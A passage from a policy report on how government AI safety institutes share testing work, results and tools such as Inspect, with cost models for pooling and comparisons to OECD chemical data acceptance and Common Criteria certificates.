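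The two countries improved the marking by giving the judge narrow factual questions, such as whether any email contained an access key, rather than asking about sensitive information in general. When staff checked a tenth of the runs in the first round, they disagreed with the judge on 6 to 7% of the correctness criteria and 18% of the safety criteria. Those rates are lower than the averages in the third exercise, although the tasks were different. Each scenario required writing 5 to 15 such questions, but other institutes can reuse them.

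### Work saved and work added

The third exercise is the clearest example of how cooperation can remove some work and create more.

| Work | Who did it | Effect of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt tasks and build simulated tools | Led by Singapore, with tasks from France and Kenya | Done once for all |
| Run the fraud and leakage tests | Singapore | Done once for all |
| Run the cybersecurity tests | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Shared out by setting, after a common baseline |
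| Provide the statistical method | UK | Done once for all |
| Translate tasks and tools | Members with speakers of each language | Added, in return for results in more languages |
| Write guides for the markers | Singapore | Added, but reusable |
| Mark transcripts by hand | Members with speakers of each language | Repeated for every language and model |
| Agree on definitions and unclear cases | All participants | Added |

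The most obvious saving came from Singapore's runs, which spared eight other participants from each having to install Moonshot, connect it to the models and get 132 simulated tools to work. The cybersecurity strand saved work with fewer complications, because the participants had nothing to translate and could divide both the settings and the analysis among themselves.

People did most of the extra work that joint testing required. Running two agents on 156 tasks each produces 312 transcripts per language, or about 2,800 in nine languages. For each transcript, markers had to decide whether the agent had passed, stayed in the right language, made sense, invented anything or contradicted itself. A team testing only in English would have had 312 transcripts to mark and could have settled unclear cases among its own staff. With nine participants, Singapore had to write detailed guides, and the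 members still spent a lot of time discussing what counted as harm.

The translations and guides can be reused for later models until the tasks stop being useful, and the members published the prompts from the second exercise with Moonshot. But marking has to be redone for each new model, and a French speaker can't mark the Korean transcripts. Countries that share a language can divide the marking between them. Kenya's marking in Kiswahili would be just as useful to Tanzania and Uganda, which are not in the Network.

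Even the richer members needed outside help. For the third exercise, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources drew on researchers from five other organisations, including a university institute and a security company. A small state might have to find translators and markers the same way.

Dividing the work also removes a check on errors. When Singapore alone runs a test, there is no second score to reveal an error like the one in the pilot, and a mistake in its set-up affects every language. Having two countries build the same test independently, as Singapore and South Korea did, restores that check but gives up most of the saving in work. It would take less work for one institute to run everything and another to repeat a small part, as Australia and Japan did in the second exercise.

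The institutes did not publicly name the three models in the Singapore–Korea tests or the agents in the third exercise. The members were studying methods, and anonymity may have made it easier to publish poor results. But a regulator outside the group can't act on the finding that "Model B" failed all 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions in Kiswahili. To use a joint test as evidence, the regulator would need the model's name and exact version, and permission to rely on another country's findings.

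## Sharing results instead of repeating tests

When Singapore ran the fraud and leakage tests in the third joint exercise, eight other participants got results in their own languages without running anything. Free software such as Inspect saves less work, because a country that downloads it still has to run every test it wants. A country that uses another's results can skip the run and most of the elicitation. But it has to trust work it did not do, and the people who control the information have to agree to share it.

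### What would have to pass between governments

A regulator that fully trusts a foreign institute needs only the score, the settings and the exact name of the model. To check the score, it needs the test log. To repeat the test, it needs the prompts, the tools, the tasks and the model itself.

| What passes | What the receiver can do with it | Who may object |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and settings | Compare models, if it trusts the sender | The developer, above all before release |
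| Logs | Rescore answers and look for faults | The developer; the owner of the tasks, since logs contain them |
| Methods, such as prompts and tools | Repeat the test on any model it can reach | Security agencies, if the method draws out a dangerous ability |
| Hazardous tasks | Run the most sensitive tests itself | Security agencies; outside groups that own the tasks |
| Access before release | Test independently while the developer can still change the model | The developer, and perhaps its government |

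A developer's objection to sharing results matters most when an institute relies on the developer to grant access voluntarily, as the British institute does. If a company learns that the institute sent results for its unreleased model to nine other governments, it can refuse access next time. The developer of an open-weight model cannot prevent testing this way, because anyone can download the model, test it and publish what they find.

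### Thurnherr's three tiers

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to pass on to the rest of the Network. For each kind of information, they would check whether it contains company secrets or sensitive research, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or endanger national security. If neither applies, the institutes should share the information by default. If either applies, they should keep it out of the Network for now, although they might still share it with a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases one by one.

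She calls the information that passes both questions "no brainers". It includes evaluation infrastructure such as Inspect, standards for testing and for estimating risk, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about how to run an institute. Sharing this information reveals little about any particular company's model and helps newer institutes contribute sooner.

The "gray area" includes detailed evaluation methods, early research, forecasts of future models' abilities, and test results that the institutes share after a model's release. Sharing detailed methods would let more institutes run a test, but an attacker could use the same prompts to draw out a dangerous ability. The risk of sharing results depends on how detailed they are. A summary of how often a model refused dangerous requests in Korean is much safer to share than a transcript in which it explained how to grow a pathogen.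 Developers may object to sharing either, though Thurnherr expects this to be less of a problem after release than before.

She reserves the "high trust" category for test results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, proprietary information such as model weights, and reports of cyberattacks on leading AI companies. A competitor could learn from early results what a company is about to sell, or a rival state could use them to catch up.

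Her main reasons for holding information back are to keep developers' trust and to avoid leaks. Companies that feel exposed may stop cooperating with an institute that can't compel them, and the institute may not know what to ask for. Leaks also become more likely with every recipient. If each of ten governments had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

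She also argues that if institutes agree on how to test, companies won't have to satisfy many conflicting demands, and developers will have less to gain by moving to the country with the weakest rules. But she warns that a young field needs some duplication, since institutes that all rely on the same research can all make the same mistake. The 2024 pilot supports her warning, because Singapore found its parsing error only after two other institutes had run the same test.

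Thurnherr asks what information would serve Britain and the United States, but a small state would rank the same information differently. It can already download Inspect, but to act before a model reaches its citizens, it would need pre-release test results, the kind of information it is least likely to receive.

Her framework also depends on conditions she expected to change, including the two institutes' privileged access to information. Britain's access has looked less secure since September 2026. An institute in that position has fewer early results to share and more reason to avoid upsetting the companies that still cooperate.

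### Canada's case for openness

By contrast, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, in its 2026 guidance, wants evaluators to publish as much as they can and to decide deliberately what to leave out. It would have them withhold dangerous questions, test sets that could end up in training data, and findings from adversarial testing that would help an attacker. An evaluator who withholds a data set should still explain how it was built and validated, and could publish some invented examples, so that outsiders can judge the test without seeing the questions.

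The two proposals differ most over sharing methods for breaking a model's safeguards. The Canadian guidance names the Network's member institutions among the trustworthy parties that could receive such methods over a secure channel. Thurnherr would have Britain and the United States decide case by case whether to give the same institutions detailed methods of drawing out dangerous abilities. The disagreement is about whether ten governments with different alliances and levels of security can all trust one another with this material. The Canadian proposal would help small members more, but it does not explain how the Network would keep the material safe once ten institutes had it.

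The guidance also doesn't cover results before release, when a developer has the most to lose. It treats developers mainly as recipients of findings. Thurnherr more realistically recognizes that they can stop the exchange by refusing access.

The guidance also makes countries more dependent on one another's results, perhaps unintentionally. It recommends that the Network's members and other impartial bodies keep some test questions hidden. It argues that only withholding a large share of a test set substantially reduces contamination, because developers can train on new questions they generate from published ones. Other countries would then have to rely on scores from whoever holds the hidden questions.

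### What governments have shared so far

The Network has mostly exchanged the kinds of information that Thurnherr considers safe. Its members share software, translated tasks and advice on methods. They also share results, but in the third exercise they withheld the names of the models.

Britain and the United States have worked together more closely. Their institutes signed a memorandum on a shared approach to testing shortly before the Seoul summit of 2024 (Atlantic Council, 2024). Late that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published reports that named the models. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. As trusted partners, the two governments exchanged findings privately while the models were still confidential and informed everyone else afterwards, which largely matches Thurnherr's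 tiers.

Other countries could read the pair's 2026 findings on Kimi K3 but could not repeat the parts that used private benchmarks. The American center still published its own assessments of Chinese models, which also gave other governments results for named models, including American models it tested for comparison.

These cases fall short of mutual acceptance, an agreement under which one country relies on another's test results instead of repeating the tests. Britain and the United States pooled their work on Claude and o1, but each still ran its own tests. Governments have practised mutual acceptance in other fields for decades, and two of their arrangements help explain what it would require for AI.

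### Chemical safety data

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to test whether it harms people, animals or the environment. If every country insisted on its own methods, the company would have to repeat its studies for each market. To prevent this, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed in 1981 to accept data from one another if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The decision, described in OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*, is legally binding, unlike anything in the Network's mission statement. The system now covers 38 OECD members and seven other countries, according to OECD's *Testing of chemicals*.

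The duty covers only the data. Each government still sets its own level of protection, so two governments can accept the same study of a pesticide and one can ban the product while the other approves it.

The guidelines describe how to carry out particular tests, while Good Laboratory Practice covers the supporting work, such as storing samples, calibrating instruments and keeping records. Each country has an authority that inspects the laboratories on its territory. RQA, a professional association for research quality, teaches that a routine inspection includes an audit or review of at least one study, and that inspectors can also examine a particular study on request.

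A team from other countries also evaluates each national inspection programme every ten years, according to OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* (2023) reports seven such visits in 2022, including visits to Norway, India and the US Environmental Protection Agency. A government that has good reason to doubt a foreign laboratory can ask that laboratory's government for information, and companies can report a country that rejects a valid study. A regulator in Chile can therefore accept a study from an unfamiliar Korean laboratory, because Korea inspects the laboratory and other governments check Korea's inspections.

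The best-known figure for what this saves comes from OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), which put the net benefit of the OECD's chemical safety work at more than €309 million a year. About two-thirds of the gross saving comes from pesticides. The calculation is

saving = new products × cost of testing one × extra markets × share of tests repeated.

About 11 new pesticides reach the market each year, and testing one costs about €21.5 million. Companies sell each pesticide in 3.5 regions on average, or 2.5 beyond the first. In a survey, companies estimated that without the system they would have to repeat 35% of the tests in each extra region. Multiplying these figures gives a saving of about €206.9 million a year in repeat testing.

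The 35% is the companies' expectation rather than an observed rate, and the estimated saving depends heavily on it. If companies had to repeat only 20% of the tests, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million. *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* calls its estimate conservative, because countries with different methods would probably reject more foreign data than the companies expected. But the estimate also assumes that a company launching a product in one region launches it in the others too, which raises the total.

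The estimate was 75% higher than the one the OECD published in 2010, but much of the increase came from adding €61 million for biocides (products such as disinfectants and preservatives), which the OECD had left out before. Without biocides, the increase is about 40%. Neither estimate includes medicines, where the savings could also be large.

Nearly all of the saving goes to companies. Governments save about €2.2 million a year by reusing one another's pesticide reviews. They spend €3.8 million on staff time and travel for the programme, and the OECD's costs add €4.5 million. Governments therefore spend more than they save on the items the OECD measured. They also gain expertise and better assessments, but the OECD did not estimate the monetary value of these benefits.

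Government institutes usually pay for their own AI evaluations, so governments would keep more of the savings from accepting one another's results than they do with pesticides. AI companies would also benefit if several countries made tests compulsory, because they could deal with one institute instead of many. At present, companies can limit the number of tests by refusing access to their models, so they have less reason than pesticide makers to support sharing results.

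In OECD's *Annex A. Responses from the survey of governments and industry*, officials estimated that a full review from another country reduces staff time by 52% for a pesticide, and that an existing assessment reduces it by 35% for an industrial chemical. Staff still have to read the foreign assessment, check that it answers their questions and apply their own law.

### Security certificates

Governments have also tried to share the results of testing software, which is closer to AI than pesticides are. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer usually pays a commercial laboratory to examine the product, and a government body checks the work and issues a certificate. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise one another's certificates. The evaluation company atsec (2012)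 explained that recognition spreads the cost over customers in many countries, while a customer who demands a separate evaluation has to bear all of it.

The standard has seven levels of depth. Until September 2014, members recognised certificates up to level 4, at which the laboratory examines some of the product's source code. Since then they have generally recognised them only up to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority. The main exception is for evaluations that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, a set of security requirements that governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together for one type of product.

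The official reason was consistency. All members agreed in the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) that common profiles would help make evaluations repeatable and comparable. Two countries objected to the limit at level 2, which suggests some thought the deeper certificates still deserved recognition.

In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Gerald Krummeck, who ran the company's evaluation laboratory in Germany, inferred that some countries no longer trusted other countries' certificates at the higher levels. He blamed the management committee for failing to hold laboratories to a common and sufficiently high standard. His company had a commercial interest in thorough evaluations, but his account fits the new rules, which kept recognition where evaluators had less room for judgement.

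Krummeck thought this was the wrong solution. He argued that products differ too much for a checklist to cover everything that matters, so a good evaluation depends on experience, as a diagnosis does. He could accept two evaluators reaching different conclusions if each gave reasons that others could follow and challenge. One reader replied that good documentation would let a second laboratory repeat the first one's tests without lowering the quality, and Krummeck agreed. Another reader said evaluations were so slow and expensive that some ended after the product had gone off the market. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, also saw a conflict between the rigid framework and fast-changing technology, and cited the growing military rivalry in cyberspace as a further problem.

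The arrangement was narrowed but still admits new members. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) announced that Cyprus had joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant. Countries in this category recognise certificates but don't issue them, so they don't need a national certification system. A similar category for AI would suit a small state that has no institute but wants to use foreign results.

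### Which conditions AI testing meets

Both arrangements rely on a stable test method, inspected laboratories, and a product that doesn't change after testing. AI testing only partly meets each condition.

Methods for testing chemicals change slowly enough for laboratories and regulators to learn them. The OECD counted about 45 new test guidelines and 51 revised ones in roughly a decade. AI task suites become outdated sooner, so the few benchmarks with a settled method, such as GSM8K, tend to be too easy for a regulator to learn much from them. The results of the most important tests, such as those of agents, still depend on the set-up. In the first round of the office tests by Singapore and South Korea, a third country could have relied on the ranking of the three models but not on the pass rates, which differed widely.

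A partial agreement could follow the example of the Common Criteria. Members could accept one another's results on narrow, automated tests with a common specification, but not on tests that depend on how well the staff prompt the model. But the excluded tests would probably include the most informative ones about serious misuse, just as the 2014 limit excluded the deeper security evaluations.

The Network has no counterpart to the laboratory inspections, but its guidance on logs, version numbers and settings resembles Good Laboratory Practice. Inspectors could check whether an institute follows this guidance even while the tasks keep changing. Visiting each of the ten members every ten years, as in the OECD system, would require one visit a year. Visiting them every two years would suit the pace of AI better and require five a year. Secrecy is a harder problem, because foreign inspectors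 might see unreleased models and classified tasks. Developers and security agencies could therefore object to inspections for the same reasons that they object to sharing results.

Logs allow some auditing without a visit, much as a chemical inspector can audit a single study. But the institute under review chooses which logs to send, while an inspector on site can ask to see the others.

The last condition depends on the kind of model. A pesticide's active ingredient is the same molecule in every country. An open-weight model comes close to this, because an institute can publish a digital fingerprint of the file it tested and another country can use it to confirm that its copy is identical. The result may not apply to compressed or further-trained versions, which are easy to make. The developer of a commercial model that runs on its own servers can change the model or its safeguards, and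 outsiders may not notice.

A receiving country could rerun a small part of the test to check for such changes. Suppose the foreign institute reported that a model succeeded on 60% of tasks, and the regulator reruns 50 of those tasks. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the regulator could detect a large change but would usually miss one of 5 points. It would also need access to the tasks, which governments may not be willing to share.

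A result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The model may succeed where it failed before if somebody finds a better prompt, connects it to new tools or gives it more computing time. This affects negative results much more than positive ones. If a foreign institute finds that a model can't break into a company's network, another country has to trust that the testers tried hard enough, and the finding may not hold for long. If the model did break in, the other country's experts can check the steps in the transcript. Governments could therefore begin by accepting one another's findings that a model can do something dangerous, since these require much less trust than findings that it can't.

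## How much pooling saves each country

Free software and foreign test results each remove part of a country's testing bill. Suppose the bill has five parts, all measured per year:

- **F**, software and infrastructure: the evaluation framework, the sandboxes and the platform on which staff run tests.
- **S**, task suites: writing, checking and replacing them.
- **R**, running: elicitation, computing and the reading of transcripts for each model.
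- **A**, adaptation: translating tasks, marking answers in local languages and testing against local law.
- **J**, judgement: the staff who interpret the results and act on them.

F and S are fixed costs, so a yearly budget has to spread them over the time the tools stay useful. At the earlier estimate of $142,500 for 285 capture-the-flag challenges, a suite that wears out after two years costs about $71,000 a year. A country that tests alone pays

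C₁ = F + S + R + A + J.

If N similar countries build the tools together and split the bill equally, each pays

C_N = (F + S)/N + R + A + J + k,

where k is each country's cost of coordination, such as meetings, common formats and arguments over unclear cases. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the saving:

C₁ − C_N = (F + S)(1 − 1/N) − k.

Joining therefore pays when k is smaller than (F + S)(1 − 1/N). Before coordination costs, each country saves half of F + S when two take part, two-thirds when three do and 90% when ten do, so adding the first partner saves a country more than adding the next eight.

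The saving is always less than F + S, however many partners join, because 1 − 1/N is always below 1 and k is never negative. A country that spends 30% of its budget on tools and tasks therefore cannot cut that budget by more than 30%.

The ceiling rises to F + S + R if the countries also accept one another's results, because then only one of them has to test each model and R becomes R/N. In practice they would probably repeat some tests as a check. If every country reruns a fraction b, its running cost is

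R × [b + (1 − b)/N],

which never falls below bR. Mutual acceptance also raises k, since somebody has to inspect the institutes, and it adds the risk of acting on another country's mistake.

### What it costs to run a test

The cybersecurity strand of the third joint exercise gives a rough idea of R. UK AISI and its partners used 119 challenges, ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so for one model with one set of settings the most they could use was

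119 × 10 × 2,500,000 = 2.975 billion tokens.

Each dollar a provider charges per million tokens adds $2,975 to the maximum bill. DeepSeek V4 Pro's output price was $3.48 per million tokens when the American center evaluated it in 2026, so the maximum would be about $10,350. At ten times that price, the maximum would be about $103,500.

Actual bills should be lower. Providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, and many attempts end well before the limit. Model F, one of the two models in the exercise, hit the limit in only about 4% of its attempts on InterCode, the easier benchmark. Its success rate there would have been above 50% even with a limit of 125,000 tokens.

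An institute can also save money by testing less. The exercise found little benefit beyond five attempts or one million tokens. Applying both limits would reduce the maximum to 595 million tokens, or about $2,070 at DeepSeek's price. This 80% cut matches the saving from splitting the original run among five countries, and any country can make it after reading the published findings. But the two models tested were weak, and stronger agents make better use of long runs. If testers raised the original token limit tenfold to suit stronger agents, the maximum would be $103,500 at DeepSeek's price.

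Research on methods also requires more than one set of settings. Besides the baseline, the exercise planned nine variations: four other temperatures, a doubled token limit, two changes to the prompt and two to the tools. If the institutes had run all ten versions on both models and both benchmarks, they would have used at most about 65 billion tokens, costing $228,000 at DeepSeek's price.

Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia each ran a common baseline, then shared out the variations. The baseline would have made up about 9% of the full set. If they had divided the rest equally, each would have run 39% of the full set, compared with 33% if nothing had been repeated. With ten institutes, the figures would be 18% and 10%. Even a small overlap makes up a larger share of each member's work as the group grows, because every member runs all of it while the rest is divided among more members.

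Staff time can cost more than tokens. Testing one model with one set of settings produces 1,190 transcripts. If each takes 20 minutes to read, reading one in ten takes about 40 hours and reading all of them takes almost 400. At $60 an hour, reading them all would cost about $23,800, more than twice the maximum token bill for DeepSeek, and elicitation would add to that. For an expensive model, tokens would cost more than staff time.

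Developers can also lower R. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will support Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, not to check the two companies' products. A small state that accepted such credits for testing might save more on computing than it could by pooling, but it would then rely on a company's generosity to test that company's models.

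### What the institutes have to spend

Countries' real budgets differ widely. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, and its *About* page also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026, the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute without saying what period it would cover.

| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m a year; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | About 250 in August 2025, some 90 of them technical; now more than 100 technical |
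| EU AI Office | €46.5m | More than 125 in autumn 2025; 35 more planned |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years; a further C$50m announced in June 2026 | – |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50m grant to its host centre from October 2022 | – |
| South Korean AI Safety Research Institute | – | 8 at launch in November 2024; about 30 planned |

The table leaves out Kenya for lack of a reliable figure. The staff numbers for Britain and all the European figures come from a 2025 Transformer news article, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, so they may be out of date.

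These totals all cover more than testing. Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gave the initial C$50 million, but The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that C$27 million would go to CIFAR, a research organisation that funds projects across the country. That left C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, for everything else. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) lists 13 projects that the institute had started with the National Research Council. Benchmarks and evaluations were only one item on the list, which ranged from deepfake detection to safe robots.

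The second C$50 million comes from *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the same department published. It is meant to pay for research, tracking new risks and "transparent evaluations of AI models". *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes a five-year strategy. If the money is spread evenly over those years, it doubles the institute's income to C$20 million a year while the two grants overlap.

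Singapore's figure is even harder to interpret. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page says the grant funds the whole Digital Trust Centre, which also helps companies develop products, runs a data-sharing sandbox for businesses and trains researchers. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that South Korea's institute planned to have about 30 staff. An earlier article in the same newspaper, *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, described three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. If the divisions are equal in size, about ten people would work on evaluation.

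The European figures are the best guide to J, because the AI Office has a law to enforce. Transformer counted well over 100 of its responsibilities, from checking compliance to imposing fines. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the units for safety and compliance alone needed at least 200 people. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. At the top of that range, 200 people would cost $24 million a year in salaries, which free testing software would not reduce.

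The EU's AI Office is itself a form of pooling. Because the 27 member states share one AI law, a single office can interpret results and act on them for all of them. Split equally, its €46.5 million comes to about €1.7 million per country. Countries with different laws can share tools and perhaps results, but each has to pay for its own work interpreting the results and acting on them.

### A worked example

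A small state that tested eight models a year entirely on its own would pay the amounts below, which are illustrative and in US dollars.

| Part of the bill | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| F | Ten engineers at $150,000 each build a platform in two years; it lasts three | $1.0m |
| S | Suites in several subjects, replaced as they wear out | $1.0m |
| R | Eight models at $100,000 each | $0.8m |
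| A | Translators, markers and legal specialists | $0.7m |
| J | Ten staff at $150,000 each | $1.5m |
| **Total** | | **$5.0m** |

Suppose that coordination costs each member $50,000 a year for every partner it has. In a group of three, k is then $100,000, and in a group of ten it is $450,000. These are the resulting costs for each country:

| Countries (N) | Share tools and tasks | Saving | Also accept all results | Saving |
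|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00m | – | $5.00m | – |
| 3 | $3.77m | 25% | $3.23m | 35% |
| 10 | $3.65m | 27% | $2.93m | 41% |

With three countries, for example, each pays a third of the $2 million for F and S ($0.67 million), the full $3 million for R, A and J, and $0.1 million for coordination. More than tripling the membership saves each country only another $120,000, because three-way sharing already saves most of its F and S costs and every new partner adds to coordination costs.

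At some point, a larger group costs its members more than a smaller one. If coordination costs c per partner, then k = c(N − 1), and the cost per country is lowest when

N = √((F + S)/c).

Here that gives √(2,000,000/50,000), or about six countries. The best number depends on how the members coordinate. If one secretariat handled coordination for everyone, k might hardly grow with N, and ten members would be better than six. If every institute had to negotiate separately with all the others about secret tasks, the best number might be two or three.

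The last two columns are optimistic because they leave out the cost of any inspections or repeated tests that acceptance requires. With ten countries, acceptance saves each one $720,000 in running costs. If inspections, repeated tests and the consequences of wrong results would cost a country more than that, it would do better to run its own tests.

Savings depend more on the share of the budget that goes to F + S than on the number of partners. With the same $5 million total and coordination costs, but without mutual acceptance, the savings are as follows.

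| F + S as a share of the budget | Saving with 3 countries | Saving with 10 countries | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| 40% | 25% | 27% | 40% |
| 60% | 38% | 45% | 60% |
| 80% | 51% | 63% | 80% |

If tools take up 10% of each country's budget, the group of ten saves its members nothing, because the cost of coordination cancels the whole gain. At 80%, pooling would cut the bill by more than half, but a country with that budget would have little left for using the tools.

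The share tends to be higher for a smaller institute, because a platform costs about the same to write whoever pays for it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million into $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, the British institute's £66 million a year is about $89 million, so an F of $1 million is about 1% of its budget, compared with a fifth of the small state's. Sharing software can therefore spare a small state one of its largest costs, but it could never save Britain much of its spending.

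### Joining late

The formula assumes that the members start together and split the cost of the tools, but Britain built Inspect and then gave it away. A country that starts now pays almost none of F, as long as somebody else pays for Inspect's upkeep. It still has to pay for people who can install the software, connect it to cloud services and keep it secure.

Suppose this costs $200,000 a year instead of $1 million, and that public task suites halve S to $500,000. The small state's cost then falls from $5 million to $3.7 million, without it having to meet with other governments. That is slightly less than it would pay in the group of three that shares only tools, and just $50,000 more than in the group of ten.

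A state can therefore get most of the saving on tools without joining the Network. A small state deciding whether to join should compare the cost of membership with what it can't download: private task suites, help from experienced staff, influence over the common methods and, above all, results. In the example, a group of ten that accepted all its members' results would cut the bill to $2.93 million, $770,000 less than with the free downloads alone.

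The state may also spend what it saves by sharing on more tests. If its budget is fixed at $5 million, the $1.3 million it saves with free tools would pay for running tests on 13 more models at $100,000 each. The real number would be smaller because it would need more staff to judge the results. A state that can afford $3.7 million but not $5 million gets an institute it would otherwise have gone without, rather than a saving of $1.3 million.

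### What nobody has measured

None of the institutes and testing organisations discussed so far has published a measurement of how much shared AI testing saved. Apollo's remark about features that would have taken months to build comes closest. When the AI Security Institute released the Engineering Playbook, it wrote that it had spent two years building its technical stack and that sharing it "lowers the barrier" for others, but it did not quantify the savings.

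Not every adopter of the British platform saves two years of work. Britain had to discover what such a platform needed, but a second team could have learned from Britain's published experience even without the code. A small state also wouldn't have built everything that an institute with 250 staff uses. It saves the work of building a smaller system, minus the work of learning and installing the British one.

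For chemicals, the OECD could estimate savings because it had a figure for every term in its formula. A similar estimate for AI would need the number of models that several institutes test, the cost of each test and the share of the work that overlaps. The report on the third exercise doesn't include enough data to work out its cost, because it lists about 70 contributors but not the time each one spent. If they averaged ten working days at $500 a day, their time cost $350,000, which is more than the $228,000 maximum calculated above for the tokens in the cybersecurity strand. If they averaged two days, it cost $70,000, so without timesheets it is unclear whether people or computing cost more.

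The next joint exercise could supply much of this with little extra work. Each institute would record its staff hours and computing bills under F, S, R, A, J and k, and note which work it would have done anyway. That note matters because Kenya, for instance, would not have translated 132 simulated tools into Kiswahili without the exercise. The translation should therefore not count as work saved by sharing, nor should all of it count as a coordination cost, since Kenya got results in its own language.

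To measure the value of a common framework such as Inspect, an institute could pick 20 evaluations it needs and randomly choose ten to build in Inspect. It would build the other ten with whatever its staff would have used otherwise. For each evaluation, it would record the hours needed to get the first reliable result and the hours spent on repairs over the following year. With only 20 evaluations, the experiment could detect a halving of the work more easily than a 10% saving. If the staff already knew Inspect, the results would also overstate its benefit to newcomers.

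To estimate the value of mutual acceptance, two institutes could test the same ten models without seeing each other's scores, then work out how much each would have saved by relying on the other and how often its conclusion would have changed. Suppose acceptance saves $90,000 per model, and one accepted result in 20 is wrong in a way that matters. Acceptance is then worthwhile only if the average harm from such an error is below $1.8 million. The harm would almost certainly be below that for a test of whether a chatbot translates politely, but a single error in a test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid could cost far more than a small state would save on testing in decades.

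## Who maintains the shared tools and who depends on them

A small state that downloads Inspect pays almost nothing for it, as long as somebody else maintains it. Maintaining it takes constant effort, because AI companies change how outside software calls their models and users keep finding faults. Everyone who uses Inspect benefits from this work whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay for it, which economists call free-riding.

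Suppose a repair costs $50,000 and would save each of ten institutes $20,000. Together they would save $200,000, but an institute that paid alone would lose $30,000. If one large institute would save $80,000, it will pay for the repair and the other nine will benefit for free. Britain is roughly in this position, since it runs nearly all its automated evaluations on Inspect. But it has little reason to pay for a repair that only Kenya needs.

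### An appeal for $50,000

Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made evaluations, ran short of money in 2025. Arcadia Impact maintained it under a contract with Britain's AI Security Institute and had asked for enough money to double its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to three. It got £53,000 for September to November, which paid for 1.2. The institute's budget was tight, and the contract price now had to include 20% value-added tax. The shortfall helped slow repairs to tests that the American center also used.

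Arcadia estimated that it had at most two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most requests on schedule. It asked private donors for $50,000 to bring the three-month budget to £90,000, and they gave the full amount. One of them, Apollo Research co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 from a grant budget and wrote that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions.

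The maintainers needed £90,000 a quarter, or £360,000 a year, which is about 0.5% of the British institute's present budget. The ten members of the Network could have paid £36,000 each to cover it, but the appeal mentions no government funder except Britain. Arcadia was asking for money, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, the project had to rely on donors even though two governments used it for safety testing and either could easily have paid the full amount.

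### Who decides what goes into Inspect

JJ Allaire started Inspect during a sabbatical at the British institute, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). The code is still in a British government account, and *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (UK AISI, 2026) lists the institute as its author. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, which he now runs and which publishes the companion tool Inspect Scout under its own name (Meridian Labs, *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents*). Anthropic describes Meridian as a non-profit and lists Inspect among Meridian's tools. Responsibility for the tools is therefore split between the British government and Meridian.

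Anyone can propose a change to Inspect by submitting a pull request, a set of code changes that the maintainers accept or reject. Allaire promised to work with people who put effort into their pull requests. But in September 2025 the software index ecosyste.ms listed no governance document, no named code owners and no security policy for the project. A foreign institute could argue for a change, but no published rule gave it a vote or the right to appeal a refusal.

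Most of the pull requests came from very few people. The AI Security Institute's entry in the same index listed 1,613 by late summer 2025. Two accounts in Allaire's name made 655 of them and one other account made 345, which together is 62%. The next most active account made 75. These figures are more than a year old and include pull requests of any size, so they only roughly indicate who did the work. But they suggest that losing two people would have hurt the project far more than its long list of contributors implies.

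Only two accounts could publish new versions of Inspect on PyPI, the site most Python users install software from. PyPI also lists Allaire's account on the packages for Inspect Evals and Inspect Scout. An attacker who took over one of these accounts could publish a malicious version under a trusted name, and institutes that update automatically would run it. An institute can protect itself by having its own staff check each new version before updating, but it then gets fixes later.

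### What the licence allows if Britain stops

If Britain stopped working on Inspect or released future versions on other terms, the MIT licence would let other countries keep using and developing the versions they already have. The licence offers no warranty, so Britain has no duty to repair anything.

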